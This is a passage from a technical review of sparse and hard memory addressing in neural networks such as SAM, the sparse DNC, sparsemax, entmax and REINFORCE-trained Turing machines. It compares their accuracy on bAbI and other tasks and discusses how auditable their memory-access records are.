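| Approximate, by tree | about 21,000 | 32.4% |

Choosing only the ten best slots improved accuracy slightly. The approximate searches lowered it, although each kept far more slots. The clustering method groups similar facts and searches the groups nearest to the question. Adding randomly sampled groups during training raised its accuracy to 53.1%, still well below that of the full softmax.

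These figures do not transfer directly to SAM. In training, the "ten best" network pooled the candidates for all the questions in a batch, so its softmax covered 1,290 facts on average, always including the correct one. Its memory was also read-only. Chandar and colleagues warn that changing the memory would make approximate search less precise, because the search methods rely on the stored vectors staying fixed. SAM changes its memory at every step, which should make its search harder, but it also updates its index as it goes. Rae and colleagues ran SAM both with an index and with exact search and compared the task errors, which do not measure how often the index missed.

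Nearest-neighbour lookup remained attractive for large memories. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2017) used it in a memory module that could recall training examples from many thousands of steps earlier. The module was fully differentiable except for the lookup.

### Speed, physical memory and learning

Rae and colleagues designed SAM for efficiency and did not test whether people could understand its records. They timed it against the NTM on a desktop computer, with four heads each. With one million slots, a forward and backward pass took 12 seconds for the NTM and 7 milliseconds for SAM with a k-d tree. When SAM searched every slot exactly, it was still more than 100 times faster than the NTM. An engineer who wants a record free of missed matches can therefore do without the k-d tree and keep much of the speed.

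The saving in physical memory does not depend on the index. Over 100 steps with 64,000 slots, the NTM needed 29 GiB, while SAM needed 7.8 MiB plus 53 MiB to set up its memory. The 7.8 MiB does not grow with the number of slots because each step stores only the changes it makes.

To find out whether sparse access makes learning harder, Rae and colleagues built Dense Access Memory (DAM), a version of SAM with dense reads. DAM also measures usage differently, as a running total of past weights that fades with time. They trained SAM, DAM and the NTM on three small tasks, with 30 random seeds each. The tasks were copying sequences of up to 20 items, recalling the value for a given key from three to six key-value pairs, and sorting 20 items by priority. SAM learned the copy task about as quickly as the dense networks and reached its final error much faster than they did on the other two. All this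 used the learning rate that worked best for DAM, so the comparison did not favour SAM.

Chandar and colleagues suggest that their own network learns faster with fewer training signals because those signals are better concentrated. A softmax over a large memory spreads the gradient thinly over many slots that hardly matter, while keeping only the top K concentrates it on the slots that would have received the strongest gradients anyway. This would also explain why the missing signal for slot 4 in the example does less harm than one might fear. Results on small tasks are not enough to establish how widely the explanation applies, because a network that has to find one useful slot among millions may start with the wrong K slots every time.

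Rae and colleagues trained SAM with two million slots, using a curriculum that doubled the maximum difficulty whenever the error fell below a threshold. On recalling values for keys, SAM passed a difficulty level of 4,000, with errors backpropagated through the whole sequence. It reached higher difficulty levels than the dense networks on all three tasks. But the dense networks had only 64 slots, chosen so that every network used about the same amount of physical memory for 100 steps. A reviewer of the paper thought that a comparison at equal numbers of slots would have been more informative. It would have separated the effect of memory size from that of the addressing method, since a network with 64 slots can hardly store thousands of pairs however it addresses them. The same applies to the Omniglot test with 100 characters, where SAM made roughly half as many errors as the dense networks.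 Rae and colleagues attributed this to SAM's larger memory.

Rae and colleagues trained networks on recall at lengths of up to 10,000 and, in the longest test, ran them at 200,000. SAM did much better than chance at that length, with and without the index. A reviewer who called the work potentially groundbreaking remarked that efficiency could not explain success on sequences so much longer than those in training, and asked what did.

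### A sparse DNC

The DNC is harder to make sparse because it also tracks the order in which slots were written. Its link matrix has an entry for every pair of slots, or four million entries for 2,000 slots. Rae and colleagues' sparse DNC replaces this matrix with two sparse ones, for moving forwards and backwards, and keeps at most eight links per row. Keeping more links did not improve learning. Reads and writes by content work as in SAM. At about 2,000 slots, the sparse version ran about 440 times faster than the DNC and used about 240 times less physical memory. Not far beyond that size, the DNC exhausted the computer's memory.

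An auditor has more slots to check for each read in the sparse DNC than in SAM. Each read combines a content lookup with a step forwards and a step backwards along the links, so its slots come from three short lists. Their number still has a fixed limit, though it is no longer K. The documentation of *pytorch-dnc* gives 13 positions for a sparse DNC with four content reads and four temporal reads.

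Links in the sparse DNC can also go stale. In the original DNC, overwriting a slot weakens every link to and from it. The sparse version's update for forward links omits one of the two terms that do this. If the network stores a fact in slot 3, then another in slot 8, and later overwrites slot 3, the forward link from slot 3 to slot 8 can survive, even though the network wrote to slot 8 before it wrote slot 3's new contents. A recorded move from slot 3 to slot 8 would then suggest an order of events that never occurred. This should be rare if the memory is large enough that the network seldom reuses slots. Rae and colleagues expected people to use memories that large, so they also replaced the DNC's scheme for freeing slots with SAM's rule.

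### Accuracy on bAbI

Rae and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 20 bAbI tasks together, without labels showing which statements mattered. They ran each model 15 times with its best settings.

| Network | Addressing | Error of best run | Mean error over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No external memory | 28.0% | 28.7 ± 0.5% |
| NTM | Dense | 17.5% | 26.6 ± 3.7% |
| DAM | Dense | 3.3% | 8.7 ± 6.4% |
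| SAM | K slots | 4.1% | 11.5 ± 5.9% |
| DNC | Dense | 5.2% | 12.8 ± 4.7% |
| Sparse DNC | K slots plus links | 2.9% | 6.4 ± 2.5% |

The comparison between DAM and SAM best isolates the effect of sparse access, because the two differ in little else. SAM did slightly worse on both measures. The paper labels the spreads as variances, but they look like standard deviations, because if 5.9 were a variance, SAM's best run would lie three standard deviations below its mean, which is unlikely in 15 runs. If they are standard deviations, the gap of 2.8 points between the means is about 1.2 times its standard error, and 15 runs are too few to show whether sparse access hurts performance here.

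Results can vary widely between training runs. On questions that require two supporting facts, the best runs of SAM and DAM both had an error of 0.2%, but the averages over all 15 runs were 30.9% for SAM and 12.1% for DAM. The spreads were large because some runs learned the task and others did not. On basic deduction, SAM had the lower average error, at 5.5% compared with 17.2% for DAM. Someone who trains a network like this should plan several runs and choose among them using held-out data.

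The sparse DNC beat the dense one by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Its best run was then the best reported result on bAbI for a network that learned its memory accesses without labels, and it failed only one task, basic induction, with an error of 54.1%. Sparse access may not explain the improvement, because the two networks also manage free slots differently and the sparse one passes no gradients through its links. The dense DNC in this comparison was also weaker than the one Graves and colleagues had trained, whose best run had an error of 3.8%.

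## Letting sparsemax set the number of slots

Martins and Astudillo define sparsemax, which lets the number of slots vary from one access to the next, as the valid set of weights that lies nearest to the scores:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\lVert w - s\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ contains every list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the four-slot example, the scores are 1.2, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5, and the nearest weights in $\Delta$ are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Their squared distance from the scores is 1.06, compared with 1.40 for the softmax weights. Zeros are common because the nearest point often lies on the boundary of $\Delta$, where at least one weight is zero.

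### Finding the threshold

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$w(i) = \max\bigl(s(i)-\tau,\,0\bigr)$$

To find the threshold, the program sorts the scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and looks for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$1 + k\,s_{(k)} > \sum_{j\le k} s_{(j)}, \qquad\text{then sets}\qquad \tau = \frac{\sum_{j\le k}s_{(j)} - 1}{k}$$

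In the example, the test passes for $k=1$ (2.2 > 1.2) and $k=2$ (3.0 > 2.2) but fails for $k=3$, because 1.9 is less than 2.5. Two slots therefore get nonzero weight, and the threshold is (2.2 − 1)/2 = 0.6. If the slots hold 10, 0, 0 and 4, the read returns 6.0, whereas softmax returned 4.46.

Equivalently, a slot gets a positive weight if the leads of the higher-scoring slots over it add up to less than 1. Slot 2 trails slot 1 by 0.2, so it gets a positive weight. Slot 3 trails slots 1 and 2 by 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6, so its weight is zero.

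### When sparsemax selects one slot

If the best slot's score is at least 1 higher than the runner-up's, sparsemax gives the runner-up a weight of 0. Every other slot trails by at least as much, so the best slot gets a weight of exactly 1, however many slots the memory has. With softmax, the weight depends on the number of slots. If one slot leads all the others by 1 and the others tie, its softmax weight is 0.475 in a memory of four slots and 0.0027 in a memory of 1,000.

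The controller can produce such a lead by raising the key strength. Slots 1 and 2 have similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, so a key strength of 10 turns the difference of 0.1 into a lead of 1. The sparsemax read then returns exactly 10, while softmax with the same key strength returns about 7.25. Sparsemax can never select a single slot with a key strength below 0.5, because cosine similarities differ by at most 2.

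### What the auditor gets

Because the zeros are exact, the contents and scores of the unlisted slots did not affect the read. If the score of slot 3 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. If it rises to 0.9, slot 3 passes the threshold and the weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The record then lists slot 3, which a fixed K of 2 would have left out.

The support, the set of slots with weights above zero, has no fixed maximum size. Near-copies of the same item can fill it just as identical blank slots do. Suppose a network has stored one fact 50 times, and the 50 scores lie within 0.02 of each other, well above all the rest. The other 49 scores' leads over the lowest of the 50 add up to at most 0.98, which is less than 1, so the record lists all 50 slots.

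An engineer can limit the number of slots by applying sparsemax to only the K highest-scoring ones. If at least one of them gets a weight of zero, the limit made no difference, because every lower-scoring slot would also have gotten zero. If all K get positive weights, the limit may have cut off slots that sparsemax would have included, and the program can flag that access in the record.

### What the zeros cost in training

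Let $S$ be the support and $|S|$ the number of slots in it. With the contents of the memory held fixed, the derivative of the read with respect to the score of slot $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s(j)} = M(j) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}M(i) \quad\text{if } j\in S, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Slots 1 and 2 hold 10 and 0, so their plain average is 5 and the derivatives are 5 and −5. The formula does not include the sizes of the weights, so a slot with a weight of 0.01 can get as strong a training signal as one with a weight of 0.99.

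As with a fixed K, a slot outside the support gets no gradient through that read. Even if the right answer were the 4 stored in slot 4, the slot's score would have to rise from −0.5 to 0.6 before slot 4 began to affect the read. The contents of slot 4 also get no gradient, so this read cannot correct an earlier write there.

Sparsemax has another drawback when it selects only one slot. The average in the formula is then just that slot's contents, so the derivative is zero for every score. If the controller selects the wrong slot, that read provides no gradient for selecting a different one. The error can still change what the network stores in the chosen slot, and other reads can change how the controller forms its keys.

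Sparsemax passes no gradient to the slots it excludes, so a network may learn to use only some of its slots. Memories that keep only the highest-scoring slots cut off the gradient in the same way. In *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters* (2019), a network that kept only the top $k$ softmax weights could end up using only a subset of its rows. Rescaling the query vectors so that they spread evenly in all directions fixed this. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding a training objective that rewards balanced use of the slots on average over a stretch of input, so individual lookups can still be sparse. Neither design uses sparsemax, but an engineer who does should check how many slots the trained network ever uses.

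### Adjusting the sparsity

Two generalisations of sparsemax let a designer choose how easily slots drop out. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) introduced sparsegen. Its simplest version divides the scores by $1-\lambda$ before applying sparsemax, where the designer sets $\lambda$ below 1. A slot is then selected alone if its score leads every other score by at least $1-\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ gives shorter lists of slots. One sentence in the paper swaps the two extremes of $\lambda$, but the equations are correct. In a memory with a key strength, dividing by $1-\lambda$ has the same effect as raising the key strength, so a controller that sets its own key strength can learn to undo the designer's choice.

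Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed entmax, which has a parameter $\alpha$:

$$w(i) = \max\bigl((\alpha-1)\,s(i)-\tau,\,0\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The threshold again makes the weights sum to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives sparsemax, and entmax approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The top slot gets all the weight when its score leads every other score by at least $1/(\alpha-1)$. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, a slot's weight and training signal both shrink smoothly to zero as its score falls to the threshold. Slots below the threshold still get no training signal.

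| Function | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Lead that selects one slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.415 | 0.340 | 0.169 | 0.076 | None |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.529 | 0.394 | 0.077 | 0 | 2 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −1 | 0.517 | 0.417 | 0.067 | 0 | 2 |
| Sparsemax | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither function puts a fixed limit on the number of slots. A shorter list doesn't necessarily explain the answer better, and Meister and colleagues found no evidence that it did in their text classifiers.

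### Exact retrieval in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them from a damaged copy. Modern versions compare the copy with every stored pattern and return a weighted average of those patterns, which is in effect a content read. With softmax, the result can be close to the original pattern but generally includes a little of the others.

*On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) replaced softmax with sparsemax and derived a tighter bound on the retrieval error. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) points out that this bound contains an extra term, so it gives no conditions for zero error. The 2024 paper supplies such conditions and proves that sparse functions can return a stored pattern exactly in one step, but only if the pattern is not a weighted average of the others. This follows from the single-slot rule, which gives the right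 pattern all the weight once it leads by enough.

*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) proves that a network with exact retrieval can still store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with their dimension. But the proof assumes that the patterns are placed optimally on a sphere, and a controller isn't constrained to place its stored vectors that way.

These networks store patterns supplied in advance. So does the forecasting network in *STanHop* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which is built from entmax Hopfield layers. Its optional external memory holds examples that the designer selects, such as influenza figures from past springs.

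### Memories that the network writes

Martins and Astudillo suggested in 2016 that sparsemax might suit networks like the NTM, and Laha and colleagues planned in 2018 to try their own functions on memory reads and writes. Neither idea seems to have led to a published test on a memory that a controller writes to, so the evidence on accuracy comes from attention over items that the network can read but not rewrite.

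Recent writable memories get their sparsity in other ways. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) selects a fixed number of top-scoring slots for each read and each write, and a write leaves the other slots unchanged. *Write What Matters* (2026) writes each token to only some of the slots but reads all of them with softmax, so retrieving a fact does not require knowing where the network stored it. A sparsemax read would also compare the query with every slot, but then drop most of them from the average.

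Writing by content would be harder, because sparsemax would spread the first write to a blank memory equally over every slot. An engineer could instead combine sparsemax reads with the write rule from Rae and colleagues' SAM. Each write would then change only the slots just read and at most one other, but this combination is untested.

### Accuracy compared with softmax

Several experiments changed only the network's attention function. Martins and Astudillo classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Laha and colleagues translated and summarised text. Peters and colleagues produced inflected word forms, such as "drawn" from "draw", in about 100 languages. Wu and colleagues, without using their external memory, forecast the temperature of electricity transformers.

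| Task and measure | Source | Softmax | Sparsemax | Adjustable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, accuracy | Martins and Astudillo | 82.08% | 82.20% | not tested |
| French to English, BLEU | Laha and colleagues | 36.38 | 36.73 | 37.27 (sparsegen) |
| English to French, BLEU | Laha and colleagues | 36.00 | 35.78 | 35.78 (sparsegen) |
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Laha and colleagues | 34.80 | 34.89 | 35.90 (sparsegen) |
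| Inflection, large training set, accuracy | Peters and colleagues | 94.36% | 94.05% | 94.44% (entmax, α = 1.5) |
| Inflection, medium training set, accuracy | Peters and colleagues | 84.88% | 84.93% | 84.93% (entmax, α = 1.5) |
| Forecast 24 hours ahead, squared error | Wu and colleagues | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.294 (entmax, learned α) |
| Forecast 720 hours ahead, squared error | Wu and colleagues | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.512 (entmax, learned α) |

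BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap with human translations and summaries, and higher is better. Lower is better for the forecasts.

On the language tasks in the table, sparsemax scores within 0.4 points of softmax, but it can do worse. The inflection figures come from networks that also used entmax to choose their output letters. When softmax chose the letters instead, and the training set was large, switching the attention from softmax to sparsemax lowered accuracy from 93.15% to 90.98%. Sparsemax also raised the error on the long forecasts by about 5%. The adjustable versions did better overall, but part of sparsegen's advantage may come from tuning. When Laha and colleagues also tuned the sharpness of softmax, softmax reached 36.63 on French to English.

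Replacing softmax with entmax or sparsemax greatly reduced the number of source positions with nonzero weight. In German-to-English translation, Peters and colleagues counted an average of 24.25 such positions for softmax, 5.55 for entmax with α = 1.5, and 3.75 for sparsemax.

Poor attention may do too little harm on these tasks for their results to predict what would happen in a memory-augmented network. On the sentence pairs, a network with no attention scored 80.99%, so attending to the wrong words might lower the score only a little. A translation network attends to the source sentence once for every word it produces, so a word excluded from one read has many more chances to get a training signal, whereas a fact in an external memory may matter to only one read.

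Associative recall is a stricter test because the network has to find a particular item. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens. A model using an adaptive form of entmax was still 95.3% accurate at 65,000 tokens, and they report that it substantially outperformed softmax. They prove that adding a low-scoring item can leave the entmax weights of existing items unchanged but always lowers their softmax weights.

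Plain entmax can exclude relevant items from sequences this long, even with a setting that works on short ones, because the spread of the scores tends to grow with the number of items. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a learned factor that depends on sequence length, much like a key strength that adapts to the size of the memory. Their transformers add a new vector for each token and never overwrite an old one, so the result does not cover stale or mixed slots.

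## Choosing one slot and training by reward

Sparsemax sets no limit on how many slots an access can touch, and a slot it leaves out gets no training signal. Drawing a single slot at random avoids both problems. The network uses its softmax weights as the probabilities, which in the four-slot example are 0.415, 0.340, 0.169 and 0.076 for slots 1 to 4. It then reads only the chosen slot, in full. The record lists one slot per head per step, and any slot can be chosen during training.

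But backpropagation can't pass through the draw, because the read jumps from slot to slot instead of changing smoothly with the scores. Gumbel-softmax approximates the missing gradient. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, keeps the draw as it is and makes choices that lead to higher rewards more likely.

### The REINFORCE gradient and its noise

If the network draws slot $i$ with probability $p(i)$ and then earns reward $R(i)$, its expected reward is $J=\sum_i p(i)R(i)$. The derivative of $p(i)$ equals $p(i)$ times the derivative of $\log p(i)$, so

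$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s(j)} = \sum_i p(i)\,R(i)\,\frac{\partial \log p(i)}{\partial s(j)} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(i)\,\bigl([i=j]-p(j)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $[i=j]$ is 1 if the network drew slot $j$ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over draws, so the program can estimate it by drawing one slot, observing the reward and calculating the term inside the expectation. It doesn't need to differentiate the reward or try the other slots. For a single access to four slots, it could compute the whole sum, but ten accesses have $4^{10}$ possible outcomes, more than a million.

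Suppose the network earns a reward of 1 for reading slot 2 and nothing for reading any other slot. If it draws slot 2, the estimated gradient for slot 2's score is 1 − 0.340 = 0.660. If it draws another slot, the estimate is zero. The mean estimate is 0.224, which correctly raises the score, but the standard deviation is 0.31. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would require averaging about 194 draws.

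Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward reduces this noise. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero and the mean gradient stays the same. A natural baseline is the average reward, which is 0.34 here.

| Slot drawn | Probability | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 | 0.340 | 0.660 | 0.436 |
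| Any other | 0.660 | 0 | 0.116 |
| Mean | | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.31 | 0.15 |

With the baseline, the network also learns from drawing a wrong slot, because this raises slot 2's score a little. About 46 draws would give the same precision as 194 without the baseline.

A baseline of 0.66 would remove all the noise for slot 2's score, since every draw would then give 0.224, but it would raise the standard deviation for slot 1's score from 0.16 to 0.26. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, derive a separate ideal baseline for each parameter, but note that the common practice is to use one number, the expected reward.

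Rarely drawn slots are harder to learn. If slot 4 held the right answer, the mean gradient for its score would be only 0.070, and the standard deviation without a baseline would be 3.5 times that. In a memory of 1,000 slots with equal probabilities, the network would draw the right slot once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the standard deviation would be 32 times the mean. Random choice can still find a slot whose score is so low that sparsemax or a fixed K would exclude it, but this may take a very long time.

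Lucky answers weaken the training signal further. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the network guesses after reading a wrong slot, it still earns the reward half the time. The mean gradient for slot 2 then halves to 0.112, while the standard deviation with an average-reward baseline stays at about 0.16. In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) observed this effect when they used Q-learning, another reward-based method, to train networks to add numbers in different bases. In base 2, a wrong sequence of moves often produced the right digit because there are only two. The median training time was 250 minutes in base 2 and about 21 minutes in base 10, even though base 10 has a much larger addition table. They concluded that rare but reliable rewards are better than frequent, noisy ones.

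### Moving a head one slot at a time

Zaremba and Sutskever applied REINFORCE to the RL-NTM, their version of the neural Turing machine, which has an input tape, an output tape and a memory tape. At each step, the controller samples a move of −1, 0 or +1 for the input head and another for the memory head, and samples whether to output a symbol. REINFORCE trains these choices. Backpropagation trains the predicted symbols and the vectors written to memory, because the error is differentiable with respect to both once the head positions are fixed.

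Each step takes the same amount of computation regardless of the tape's length, but a head needs at least 49 steps to move from slot 1 to slot 50. The controller receives the memory values in a small, fixed-size window around the head, so each position in the log of head positions identifies a short range of slots rather than a single slot.

Zaremba and Sutskever tested two controllers on five tasks. One was an ordinary LSTM. The other, which they called the direct-access controller, added gated connections that could copy the current input symbol straight to the memory or output, and memory contents to the output.

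| Task | What the network has to do | Memory tape | LSTM | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Repeat the input | No | Solved | Solved |
| DuplicatedInput | Output one of every three identical symbols | No | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse | Output the input backwards | No | Failed | Solved |
| RepeatCopy | Output the input two or three times | No | Failed | Solved |
| ForwardReverse | Reverse the input when the input head can only move forwards | Yes | Failed | Solved |

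The direct-access controller solved all five tasks, but only ForwardReverse used the memory tape. The other four show that REINFORCE can train a head to move over a read-only input. Zaremba and Sutskever concede that the direct-access design suits tasks that rearrange symbols and would not help with many others.

Their execution traces are easy to follow. Each row gives the head positions and the output, if any, at one step. In a successful ForwardReverse run, the network reads to the end of the input, storing symbols without producing any output, and then uses the memory to output them in reverse. Another trace shows a failed run on a harder version of RepeatCopy, in which the input head could only move forwards. The network should have copied the input to memory and worked from there, but its memory head moved at random. The trace shows where the run went wrong, which an accuracy score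 would not.

Zaremba and Sutskever used several training techniques, all of which they describe as crucial. They credited each action only with the rewards that came after it, used a baseline for each time step, and trained a second LSTM to predict the reward. This second network read the whole input first so that it could predict a lower reward for a difficult example. Even with these techniques, the main network could solve only sequences of about five symbols without a curriculum of gradually longer examples. The curriculum increased the length by one whenever the error fell below 0.2, with at least 100 updates between increases, because several quick increases in a row made learning fail. The network either learned a task within 20,000 updates or never learned it.

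Debugging this kind of training also takes work. Zaremba and Sutskever's first implementations were wrong, and they found the errors only after building a checker. The checker uses a version of the task small enough to run through every possible sequence of actions, so it can compute the exact gradient and compare it with the code's result. Checking the gradient by sampling would have taken billions of samples.

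The RL-NTM sorted reasonably well, but its ad hoc procedure relied heavily on the controller's own memory, so a log of head positions would omit much of how it sorted. The network could not learn long additions, and Zaremba and Sutskever concluded that learning memory access patterns with REINFORCE seems difficult.

### Drawing a slot from the whole memory

Gulcehre and colleagues' dynamic neural Turing machine (D-NTM) lets a head jump to any slot. It is also the most direct test of hard addressing, because they trained it with both soft and hard addressing on the same tasks.

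The controller compares its key with each slot's contents and its fixed address vector. Because the address vectors differ, the controller can tell the slots apart even when the memory is blank. To favour slots that the head has not used recently, the network subtracts a running average of past scores from the current scores, scaled by a gate that the controller sets. The network ignores reads and writes to one dummy slot, so an entry for that slot in the record means the head did nothing.

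In training, the hard D-NTM picks each slot at random, with probabilities set by the weights. In use, it always picks the slot with the highest weight, so an auditor who reruns it on the same input gets the same record. This switch can change the network's behaviour considerably. With the example weights, it picks slot 1 for 41.5% of reads in training and for every read in use. If slot 2 holds the answer, the success rate falls from 34% to zero.

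The reward is the log probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Gulcehre and colleagues subtract its running average, divide by its running standard deviation, and subtract the reward that a separate baseline network predicts for that input. They also add a term that rewards more even probabilities, which keeps the network exploring. As in the RL-NTM, backpropagation trains the stored contents and the answer.

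Every read and write in a story receives the same reward. Zaremba and Sutskever's trick of crediting each access only with later rewards doesn't help when the answer comes at the end, because all the accesses come before it. If one bad write makes the answer wrong, training discourages the good accesses along with the bad one.

### The penalty for reading unwritten slots

With a recurrent controller, Gulcehre and colleagues found that they had to discourage the network from ignoring its memory. One of their measures was to train the controller to predict the next input as well. Another was the read-write consistency penalty, which counters the misuse of address vectors as extra parameters:

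$$R_{\mathrm{rw}} = \lambda\sum_{t}\Bigl(1-\Bigl(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s\le t}w^{w}_{s}\Bigr)^{\!\top}w^{r}_{t}\Bigr)^{2}$$

With hard addressing, the product inside the brackets is the share of all writes so far that went to the slot the head now reads. If the network has made ten writes to ten different slots, the penalty is $0.81\lambda$ for reading one of them and $\lambda$ for reading a slot it never wrote to. The penalty therefore favours written slots, but only slightly in this case.

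The penalty also encourages the network to write everything to one slot, because it reaches zero only if all ten writes went to the slot that the head reads. That would make the contents harder to trace. A penalty based only on whether a slot had received any write would avoid this, but Gulcehre and colleagues did not test one.

### Hard and dense addressing on bAbI

Gulcehre and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 20 bAbI tasks, using 10,000 examples per task. A recurrent encoder turned each statement into a single vector, so the network took in one statement at a time. The recurrent controller used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler. In some versions, each head could access the memory three times per statement.

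| Controller | Accesses per statement | Dense, mean error | Hard, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 1 | 29.51% | 27.93% |
| Recurrent | 3 | 24.24% | 21.79% |
| Recurrent, simpler statement encoding | 1 | 27.02% | 24.98% |
| Recurrent, simpler statement encoding | 3 | 26.36% | 24.05% |
| Feedforward | 1 | 12.81% | 68.30% |

With a recurrent controller, hard addressing did slightly better in all four comparisons. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that some tasks require precise retrieval of a stored fact, which a blurred read makes harder. They point to the task on lists and sets, where the error with three accesses fell from 11.02% to 0.74%. They were surprised that hard addressing also learned the first task faster, and attribute this to the difficulty of learning to write densely.

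The advantage is less solid than it looks from the averages. In the first row, basic coreference alone accounts for 1.36 points of the 1.58-point drop in average error across the 20 tasks, because its error fell from 31.45% to 4.16%. With three accesses, hard addressing had lower error on 12 tasks, higher error on six and the same error on two. On questions that need two supporting facts, its error was 15.6 points higher. The tables don't include the spread over random seeds. Rae and colleagues' results on the same tasks varied by several points from run to run, so differences of around two points could easily be due to chance.

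These figures also don't show whether the D-NTM is better than SAM, because Rae and colleagues trained SAM on all 20 tasks together and encoded the statements differently.

With the feedforward controller, hard addressing raised the error by more than 55 points, to 68.30%, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance. This happened even though Gulcehre and colleagues trained their feedforward networks for four times as many updates as the recurrent ones. An LSTM with no external memory had an error of 36.41%.

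This is probably because a feedforward controller can use an earlier fact only if it writes it to a slot and later reads that slot. If both heads chose at random among 120 slots, they would match once in 120 attempts on average, and a question that needs two facts would require two matches. A recurrent controller can hold some of the facts in its state, so it earns some rewards while its memory accesses are still poor.

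So hard addressing hurt performance most when the controller had no memory of its own, which is also when the access record would have been most informative. The good results with the recurrent controller may mean that REINFORCE found the right slots, or that the network could do without them. The error rates are consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them requires testing whether the network bypasses the external memory.

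One plotted example supports the first interpretation. On a story from the task about agents' motives, a hard D-NTM read the correct supporting fact, even though that fact was not labelled in training. But Gulcehre and colleagues note that their hard networks usually read empty slots when given several accesses, so a record of three reads per statement may contain only one that matters.

Learning to write to memory seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Two networks with read-only memories, which stored each statement as it came without learning where to write or what to erase, had lower mean errors of 4.24% and 2.81%. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning to manipulate and store the input.

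### Starting dense and ending hard

Gulcehre and colleagues improved the feedforward network by training it with dense addressing at first and gradually switching to hard. For each batch of examples, the program uses dense addressing with probability

$$p_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}}$$

where $n$ rises by 1 after a fixed number of batches. Training is fully dense at $n=0$, half dense at $n=3$ and 10% dense at $n=99$. The early dense batches send an error signal to every slot, so the heads can learn roughly where to write and read before they have to commit to one slot.

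| Feedforward D-NTM | Mean bAbI error |
|---|---|
| Dense in training and use | 12.81% |
| Hard from the start | 68.30% |
| Dense in training, hard in use | 57.21% |
| Gradual switch, hard in use | 37.79% |

The gradual switch nearly halved the error. On the task about agents' motives, it cut the error from 76.56% to 9.79%, but on questions with two supporting facts the error stayed at 76.67%. The average error is still slightly higher than that of the LSTM with no external memory.

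Training with dense addressing and then simply switching to hard addressing produced a network that performed poorly, though still better than one trained with hard addressing from the start. In the two-write example, the later layers would have learned that a blurred read of 3.9 means a stored 10, but not how to interpret the 10 that hard addressing returns.

### Images and associative recall

In another experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues fed the D-NTM images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, in a shuffled order, and trained it to identify the digit after the last pixel. With a recurrent controller, dense addressing reached 93.4% accuracy. Hard addressing reached 92.3% with the baseline network that predicts the reward for each input, and 89.6% with a plain moving average as the baseline. The input-dependent baseline therefore raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which left hard addressing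 1.1 points behind dense addressing. It also sped up training, but the network overfitted sooner.

An LSTM with no external memory scored 89.8% on the same task, so the memory can add only a few points here.

Associative recall depends much more on finding one particular item. The dense D-NTM learned both copying and associative recall, while the hard one learned only copying. Gulcehre and colleagues used the moving-average baseline and left out the consistency penalty for these tasks, so the hard model might have succeeded with a better training recipe. The failure still matters, because someone who wants an auditable memory is likely to need it to fetch a stored item on request.

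### Finding a slot by turning left or right

The most successful early network of this kind, introduced in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (Andrychowicz and Kurach, 2016), stores its memory slots as the leaves of a binary tree. Each branching point holds a vector that summarises the slots below it, which a small network computes from the two vectors directly beneath. The controller starts at the top and samples left or right at each branching point until it reaches a leaf. Finding one of 32 slots takes five choices, and finding one of 1,024 takes ten.

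At the start of training, every turn is random, with equal odds of going either way, so the chance of reaching a particular leaf out of 32 is still 1 in 32. The tree helps because the same small network chooses every turn, so what it learns at one branching point applies at all the others. The network can also be used on a larger tree without new parameters.

Andrychowicz and Kurach trained the network to choose turns using REINFORCE with baselines and an exploration bonus. Their curriculum began with small trees and doubled the size whenever the error fell below a threshold. They also replaced the original reward, the log-probability of the whole output, with the share of output bits that the network was more likely than not to get right, which worked better.

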